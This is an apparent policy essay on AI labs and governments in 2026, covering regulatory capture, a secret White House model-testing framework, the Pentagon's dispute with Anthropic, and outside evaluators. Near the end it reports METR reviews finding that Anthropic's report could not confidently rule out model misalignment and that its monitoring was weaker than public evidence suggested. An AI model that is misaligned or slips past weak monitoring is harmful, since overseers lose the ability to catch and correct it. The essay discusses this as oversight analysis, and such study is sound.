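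The definition is also broad enough to include hyping a technology, complaining of unfair rules and disregarding existing laws. A company can break copyright law without influencing a regulator, so the 249 instances are not a count of captured policies. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their call for policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency goes further than the counts support. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics and as evidence about the arguments that accompany them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

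Neither method can establish the causal part of Carpenter and Moss's test. An expert may see a company lobby for a rule and then see the rule pass, but officials might have passed it anyway. News coverage misses secret influence, and the amount of coverage grows when journalists become more interested in a subject. Better evidence would come from comparing drafts before and after a company commented on them, or the decisions of similar officials with and without close relationships to a lab. Even then, a difference might mean only that the lab had pointed out a real mistake.

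### The August 2026 framework

The voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release is a good case for this test, because some of the companies it covers helped shape it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to The Next Web, and an official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. The finished document is dated 31 July 2026, and officials discussed it with companies at the White House on 4 August.

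Accounts differ on who attended. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Both can be right if some small firms attended only part of the day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

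Companies outside the process could not read the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the executive order did not require publication. Smaller labs worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Tom Chavez, a start-up investor, and Arthur Rothrock, who runs a company that makes AI software for lawyers, gave statements supporting a lawsuit to obtain the text.

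On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to President Trump to call for the framework's publication (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but argue that sharing a framework only with the largest AI companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Senators had also asked the administration to explain its standards, and Senator Schiff's office (2026) requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

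#### Why the administration kept it secret

According to The Next Web, an official gave a rather thin explanation in August: the White House did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The lawsuit produced a fuller one. The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested the framework and the legal authority for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the 132 pages the government had handed over by mid-September revealed very little.

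On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law protects information companies share about cyber threats, and that some records contain confidential business information while others reveal advice to the president or internal deliberation. No court appeared to have ruled on these claims by early November, and the framework still appeared to be unpublished in early December 2026.

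Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If a threshold were published, a foreign government could learn which hacking abilities the NSA fears most, and a developer could keep a model's score just below the threshold. It is harder to see how an enemy could use a description of who reviews a model, for how long and with what right of appeal. The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption covers only classified information. Perhaps someone classified all or part of the document later.

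Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to labs listing the "trusted partners" that could have a model before its release. The government says it drew these partners from customer lists the labs had submitted. This is a practical way to begin, since the labs know who uses their models. But it may also give a lab's existing customers a head start over others, and outsiders cannot check whether officials added many names of their own.

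#### Does it meet the definition?

Most people would agree that it is in the public interest for the government to find out about a model with dangerous hacking abilities before criminals can use it.

It is less clear whether policy moved away from that interest. An earlier plan had a 90-day review, and the final order allows at most 30 days, which is closer to what a company in a hurry would want. But 30 days may be enough if the testers are well prepared. The exemption for open-weight models looks worse, since it leaves out the Chinese releases that Nolan describes as Washington's greatest worry, though Chinese developers would have been unlikely to submit models to the NSA anyway. The rest of the policy is hard to judge while the text is secret. Nolan's source said that the policy did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the conditions that determine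 whether it covers a model.

The evidence that industry caused these choices is even weaker. Axios reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and an advocate of open-source AI, met President Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the August meeting. The timing is suggestive, but the administration's AI action plan had favoured open models a year earlier. The exemption also spares some competitors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which does not fit a simple account of those three companies writing the rules for themselves. The administration had forced Anthropic to disable two models in June, so it was evidently willing to defy a lab.

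The framework had several conditions for capture, including selective consultation, secrecy and possible commercial benefits for the companies consulted. The public evidence does not show that capture happened. The most useful evidence would be the labs' comments on the draft, together with the versions from before and after those comments. In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of the vulnerability clearinghouse, the trusted partners and the legal authority. Even a complete victory in court might not reveal how much the labs influenced the draft.

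### Can safety advocates capture policy too?

Some critics think the greater danger is too much regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI regulation. The name comes from laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. R Street compares sincere safety advocates to the Baptists and the leading labs to the bootleggers, because the labs can afford to comply with rules that would hold back smaller firms.

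R Street argues that competition gives the labs a strong motive to seek regulatory capture. Leadership in AI has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A company under that much pressure might well want the state to slow down its rivals. Advocates can unintentionally help it by persuading lawmakers that safety is the main issue and making the resulting rules look public-spirited.

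The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave this theory little support. Only three discussed attempts to use AI policy against competitors. One thought labs were not yet trying to do so because they had not commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies, now that Anthropic's quarterly revenue has passed $16 billion. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That argument still holds for companies that train frontier models, but it is weaker for a start-up that adapts someone else's model or releases a small one.

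The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against California's heavier duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and so mostly burden the companies that R Street suspects of wanting them. A secret review that gives some models an unofficial seal of approval is much more likely to protect incumbents. R Street signed the letter asking for the framework's release, and one of its fellows, Adam Thierer, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress also calls it a licensing system in practice.

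People who allege capture can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation, citing Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. Other industries may also want to capture AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the business of lawyers, health care companies, universities and the media, all of which could press a central regulator for protection. An agency could therefore be captured even if it kept every lab at a distance.

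### Can officials do without the labs' expertise?

Labs can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that nobody can regulate a technology without talking to the people who build it. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. The former staffer they interviewed described a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired senior officials who once fought cybercrime. These witnesses mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, and lawmakers would have missed the helpful information if they had refused to hear them.

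The reply is strongest for facts that only a lab has, such as what an unreleased model did in a test, and weaker for drafting rules. Labs can say whether a testing deadline is practical, but lawyers, academics and former regulators know at least as much about how to write one that companies will obey. Officials who need a lab's expertise to write a rule can still let everyone else read the rule afterwards.

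## What happens when governments are divided or turn the relationship to their own ends?

A reader commenting on Hatfield-Dodds's essay called his sentence about trusting relationships "too simplistic". The reader objected that a government is not a single actor, so one office may trust a lab while another is hostile to it. Most modern governments also give several offices overlapping powers, and many of these offices can block a decision that none of them could make alone.

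The objection suggests that good relations are fragile. If a lab depends on five government offices and has an independent 90% chance of getting on well with each, it has only a 59% chance of getting on well with all five (0.9⁵). Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a good test of the objection, because it had a bitter dispute with the Pentagon while working closely with other agencies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

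Until late 2025 the Pentagon seemed to trust Anthropic a good deal. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording.

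Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

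Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from working with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each restriction. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Officials had more reason to defer to Anthropic about the reliability of its own model, on which it is an authority, than about surveillance, where its view is partly a judgement about law and politics.

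The Pentagon's main reason was that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. His doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, an America First Policy Institute statement, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't plan around a vital tool if the vendor reserves control over its lawful uses.

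That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk. Everyone agreed the Pentagon could change suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the department tests each version before using it. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon does depend on Anthropic for new versions, which the company could train to behave differently, but it depends on every other lab in the same way.

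### Why two courts disagreed

On 9 March Anthropic sued in California over one designation and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the other. Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk described the result as a split, in which Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but could still serve other agencies.

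On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law behind the first designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also held that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. In her view, the government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust".

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that it rests on a broader law from 2018, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority held that this includes a company with good motives. It also accepted that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting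 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

The two laws explain much of the difference, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". That is awkward for the Pentagon, since an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to write it. The email fits the appeals court's account better, because a dispute about a contract term could end as soon as both sides agreed on the wording.

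Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wrote that Congress did not intend the 2018 law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, her colleagues suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of a vendor could together justify treating that vendor as a potential risk. If that view prevails, a lab that an official distrusts could lose its market.

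On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to grant a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in force, and Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

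### Cooperation with the rest of the government

Anthropic kept working with other parts of the government throughout the case.

| Date in 2026 | The dispute | Other dealings with the government |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 April | The D.C. Circuit leaves the second designation in force | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, after briefing several agencies |
| 17 April | Both lawsuits continue | Amodei and senior White House officials discuss working together on Mythos |
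| May | The D.C. Circuit hears the case | CAISI has renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic |
| 2–3 September | Michael says Anthropic is still a supply chain risk | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says "We trust Anthropic" |
| 25–29 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | Trump signs the White House Accord with Anthropic and five other companies |

The Defense Department was itself divided. It has officially called Anthropic a security risk, yet the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director also decides which models are covered frontier models, so Anthropic is supposed to confide in one part of the same department.

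The reader's objection was right about Anthropic but incomplete, because much of the government did act together for about four weeks, from Trump's announcement until Lin's first ruling. Agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic, such as the Treasury and the State Department, started dropping Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders interrupted those evaluations, but a dispute over weapons and surveillance could have cut off information about an unrelated danger.

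After the court suspended the ban, divisions within the government protected its relationship with Anthropic. The company could still warn the White House and civilian agencies about cyberattacks because the Pentagon could not decide for them whether to deal with it. A single government AI office would be simpler for labs to deal with, but a lab that fell out with that office would have no one else in government to warn.

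Lutnick's reason for trusting Anthropic was that "they've done what we asked" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). That is a reason to expect obedience, but it has little to do with whether Anthropic would tell him something he didn't want to hear.

### How can a voluntary channel become a means of control?

Officials can only ask a lab to delay a model if they know about it, so early notice gives them a chance to object as well as time to prepare. Even if no law requires the lab to comply, it usually wants other things from the same government, such as contracts, permission to export and freedom from a damaging label. So it agrees, and officials come to expect the same next time.

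The US government influenced who could use new models at least four times between June and September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What officials wanted | Authority | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | No release of Anthropic's latest models to foreign nationals | Export controls, which are legally binding | Anthropic disabled two models temporarily |
| June | GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners, with official approval of each customer | A request from the White House | OpenAI agreed |
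| July | Official approval of who may use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI | A programme the White House calls voluntary | The labs' partner lists began to need approval |
| September | New models to go to US testers before AISI | A request from the White House | Anthropic withheld a model from AISI, and OpenAI declined to comment |

#### The export restriction

Only the restriction on Anthropic clearly had the force of law. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had stopped the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This was probably the restriction that led Anthropic to disable two models in June. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have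 to switch a model off for everyone.

Export controls have a security purpose, but some officials also value them as leverage over labs. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael argued in October that the controls could restrain AI companies. The Commerce Department administers most US controls on technology exports and also houses CAISI, so a lab that shows CAISI a model's dangerous ability is showing it to the department that could restrict the model.

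#### The release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the government's request for this restriction to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

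*OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview. Executive Order 14409 had ruled out compulsory licensing three weeks earlier, and officials did not finish the framework for voluntary reviews until the end of July. The White House was therefore asking to approve individual customers before it had settled the terms of those reviews.

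#### Who may use restricted models

Until July, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the government had taken over these decisions through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

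The executive order supports something in between, since it has the developer and the government choose trusted partners together. Joint selection gives the government a veto if the lab can't go ahead without its approval. The government later sent labs official messages telling them who their trusted partners were, which suggests it had at least a large say in the choice.

#### AISI's access

In September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the labs were American companies and that "this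 has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Anthropic had already declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The model was available only to some US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. According to Politico, the company appeared to have agreed to the request, though the public dates don't show when officials made it.

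AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Labs had voluntarily let AISI test earlier models, so it had no legal right to insist on access. Neither side appears to have published a limit on how long the American review may take.

### Is the extra security worth the cost?

The security case for staged releases is strong. The danger from a model that can find thousands of software flaws depends on who uses it, and the government may know that a prospective customer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. A lab also has a financial reason to release widely and soon. If officials hold a model back for a few weeks while defenders repair the worst flaws, the delay may benefit the public a lot while hurting the lab only a little.

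The case for making AISI wait is weaker. The institute tests models but does not sell access to them, and it belongs to the government of a close ally. Another copy of a model does add to the risk of theft, and Washington may reasonably want its own systems repaired first. But AISI has found serious flaws in American labs' products before and may find some that US testers miss, so delaying its tests would also delay some of the information the White House receives.

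Britain and other allies are also worse off. They use much of the same software as the United States, so a flaw that endangers American hospitals probably endangers theirs. A British official who can't test a new model has to rely on what Washington or the lab chooses to pass on. That may be enough if US agencies share their findings quickly, but if they don't, British defenders may learn what the model can do at about the same time as attackers.

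Informal requests are also hard to challenge. Anthropic could fight the supply chain label because the Pentagon had to cite a law and give written reasons, which a judge then compared with officials' emails. OpenAI had nothing comparable to take to court in June. A customer who is denied approval may not find out who made the decision or why. Formal powers have drawbacks too, since the label has stayed in force for most of a year while Anthropic contests it, but a lab can at least look up in a statute what officials may demand.

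### Will labs become less candid?

A lab that expects officials to delay its models has a reason to tell them less. A 30-day delay to a model that would have raised revenue by 5% would cost Anthropic about $270 million, based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. A lab could avoid the delay by understating a model's abilities, or by telling officials about it only when it was ready to launch.

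The Pentagon dispute gives labs another reason for caution. Michael wrote that Anthropic had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic said the department could call it to ask for an exception to its limits. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but the Pentagon used it as evidence of a security risk. Amodei had also been frank about what Claude could not safely do. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its refusal rather than for this frankness, but that distinction may not reassure other labs much.

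Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about AI's dangers. They were all supporting Anthropic's side, so their statements are better evidence of fear than of anyone actually staying silent.

So far, labs do not appear to have stopped sharing important findings, such as Mythos's abilities and the weaknesses in current cryptography. But those findings made the labs' models look impressive, so they are weak evidence about whether labs have begun to withhold embarrassing results.

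### Does trust survive a change of government?

Testing arrangements have survived changes of government fairly well. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed under President Biden in 2024 continued under President Trump, although CAISI later renegotiated them. In Britain, the labs promised Rishi Sunak's government early access in 2023, and AISI kept testing models under Keir Starmer. AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 when Andy Burnham was prime minister, but the decision came from Washington.

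Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon, by contrast, broke down without a change of president or defence secretary. Hegseth was already in office and Anthropic's limits on military use were in place when the department awarded the company its contract in July 2025. He later changed his policy on contract terms, a risk that a lab worried only about the next election would have missed.

Personal relations still matter. Curi reports that personality differences worsened the clash between Amodei and the administration, and that Anthropic gave another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in its dealings with the White House. This did not change Michael's mind. Relations with some officials had improved by September, but Anthropic had also done what Lutnick wanted by then, so it is hard to tell how much Brown's larger role helped.

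## What keeps a close relationship informative and accountable?

Most arrangements between AI labs and governments are only two or three years old, so comparing older close relationships between companies and officials in aviation and banking helps show which safeguards matter. Some of those relationships encouraged people to be candid, while others made officials deferential to the companies.

### Evidence from aviation and banking

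On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration began collecting reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power over them.

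NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from each report, enter it in a public database and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. The FAA may not use a report against the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Someone who broke a rule by mistake and told NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. The volume is good evidence that people are willing to report, but poor evidence of how common any hazard is, because a pilot who needs the protection has more reason to write in than one who doesn't.

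The FAA's relationship with Boeing was closer and worked much worse. The agency let some Boeing employees carry out safety checks on its behalf because they knew the aircraft better than FAA engineers did. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on bad data from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

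Bank supervisors had more power than NASA or Boeing's delegated employees. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 report found that they deferred to the banks, looked less hard for problems and were less forceful about the problems they found. One reason was that they relied on the goodwill of bank staff for information and thought they would get more of it by avoiding confrontation. They also feared contradicting their own superiors.

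| | NASA's reporting system | Boeing and the FAA | New York Fed supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the information | An agency that could not punish | Employees of the company under review | Officials who worked closely with the banks |
| What candour brought the speaker | Some protection from penalties | Delay to the employer's product | Tougher supervision |
| Who else could find out | Accident investigators, controllers and other crew | A small number of FAA engineers | Few people, because bank supervision is confidential |
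| What the public saw | Reports without names | Little before the crashes | Little before the crisis |

Access and legal powers are not enough to prevent deference. The New York Fed had both, but its supervisors held back because they feared losing the banks' cooperation. NASA does not have this problem, because it does not negotiate with pilots and loses nothing if one of them dislikes it. Pilots also risk more by staying silent than by reporting, since a controller may report the same event. Boeing's delegated employees had the opposite incentives, because they were paid by the company whose schedule they might delay.

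The comparison between aviation and AI is weakest on anonymity. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, maintain or direct aircraft, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a few labs train frontier models, so an engineer at a rival lab could probably guess which one had sent a report. Protection from penalties is also easier to justify for a tired pilot who makes a mistake than for a company that weighed the risks and went ahead. Pilots risk their own lives along with their passengers', and a crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI model that a company uses only internally might cause harm that nobody outside the company notices.

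### Public expertise

An agency with its own experts can ask better questions and relies less on a lab's goodwill to get answers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours a larger CAISI, complains that briefings to American policymakers are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized", partly because the government has too few people who could discuss the subject in more depth.

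CAISI has about $15 million a year. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and it has half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so the whole budget would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computers. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in President Trump's AI action plan. A minimal version, with basic tests and little capacity to work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Claude Mythos Preview came out.

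IFP built its estimate by listing CAISI's tasks, estimating the staff each would need, and adding support staff, contracts and computing power. It consulted organisations that evaluate AI, which might benefit from a bigger budget, but it published its spreadsheet so that others can check the sums. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish CAISI in law, thinks it probably needs a similar amount, close to $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $84 million every 11 hours.

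Britain has already funded something like IFP's larger version. By 2025 AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has found serious flaws that labs missed and published findings that labs might have preferred to keep quiet, which supports the case for spending. The money would be harder to spend well in Washington, because the ordinary federal pay scale tops out at about $195,000. A Cato Institute scholar quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* says fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government.

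IFP's formula allows only about $6 million for computing power. That may be too little, since AISI found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers raise its computing limit. IFP also wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. This would bring in money quickly, but if labs paid for fellowships at the agency that tests them, the agency would depend on them in a new way. A fee set by law and charged to every large lab would be safer, because no lab could threaten to withdraw it.

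### A seat for public interest groups

In a 1991 article on "tripartism", Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite looked for a way to keep the benefits of cooperation between regulators and companies without the capture that tends to come with it. When the same people deal with each other for years, a company has reason to comply willingly and a regulator has reason to forgive honest mistakes. But familiarity also makes it easier for the company to win the regulator over.

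They proposed adding a public interest group with the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and sue or prosecute the company as the regulator can. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If it had a 30% chance of capturing each, and the two chances were independent, it would have a 9% chance of capturing both. But if the same donors, friendships and job offers influence both, the chance could be close to 30%.

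Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to capture the group too. Their remedy was to let rival groups compete for the seat, so that a group that had grown too close to a company could be replaced. This could be difficult in AI safety, where many of the organisations with enough technical skill recruit from the labs or depend on a few donors. A group might also be so hostile to a company that cooperation broke down.

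In the United States, miners' representatives have had the right to accompany federal mine inspectors since 1977. Alison Morantz (2013) found that unionised coal mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29–83% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines. Unions do much more than accompany inspectors, so the study does not isolate the effect of that right, but it does suggest that people with a direct stake in safety can improve it.

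For AI, the right group would depend on the subject. A trade union could join talks about employment data, and independent security researchers could join talks about software flaws. Some participants would need security clearances, which take time and let the government veto candidates it finds awkward. But most employment data isn't secret, so a labour ministry could invite a union to its next meeting with a lab without waiting for a new law.

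### Outside evaluators

Labs have been more willing to give access to technical evaluators than to public interest groups. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. For one in March, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026).

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating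 a key field. An official who read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion from inadequate evidence, and could not have relied on the same reasoning for a more capable model.

METR's work in the autumn showed how the public version of a report can mislead. Anthropic had written in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that would have been most useful to a policymaker.

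Over eleven weeks ending in late October, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

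Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is legitimate, since revealing how to do research faster could speed up the race that worries METR. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

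#### Who controls the evaluator?

The terms of access have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed that October review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the review was quite critical. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the private version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

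Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free to analyse the data.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to step aside from an audit. SE Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but goes too far in treating it as no check at all. METR disclosed a miscounted survey answer and an understated estimate that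 the public would not otherwise have known about.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors who work inside banks when he proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier lab. Beim's report shows a risk of that model, because supervisors with far more authority than METR became deferential, partly to keep banks sharing information with them. METR has even more to lose from offending the lab that hosts it.

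Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and notice which evaluators were too friendly to labs. She also thinks labs' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend their time producing new evidence rather than checking those claims.

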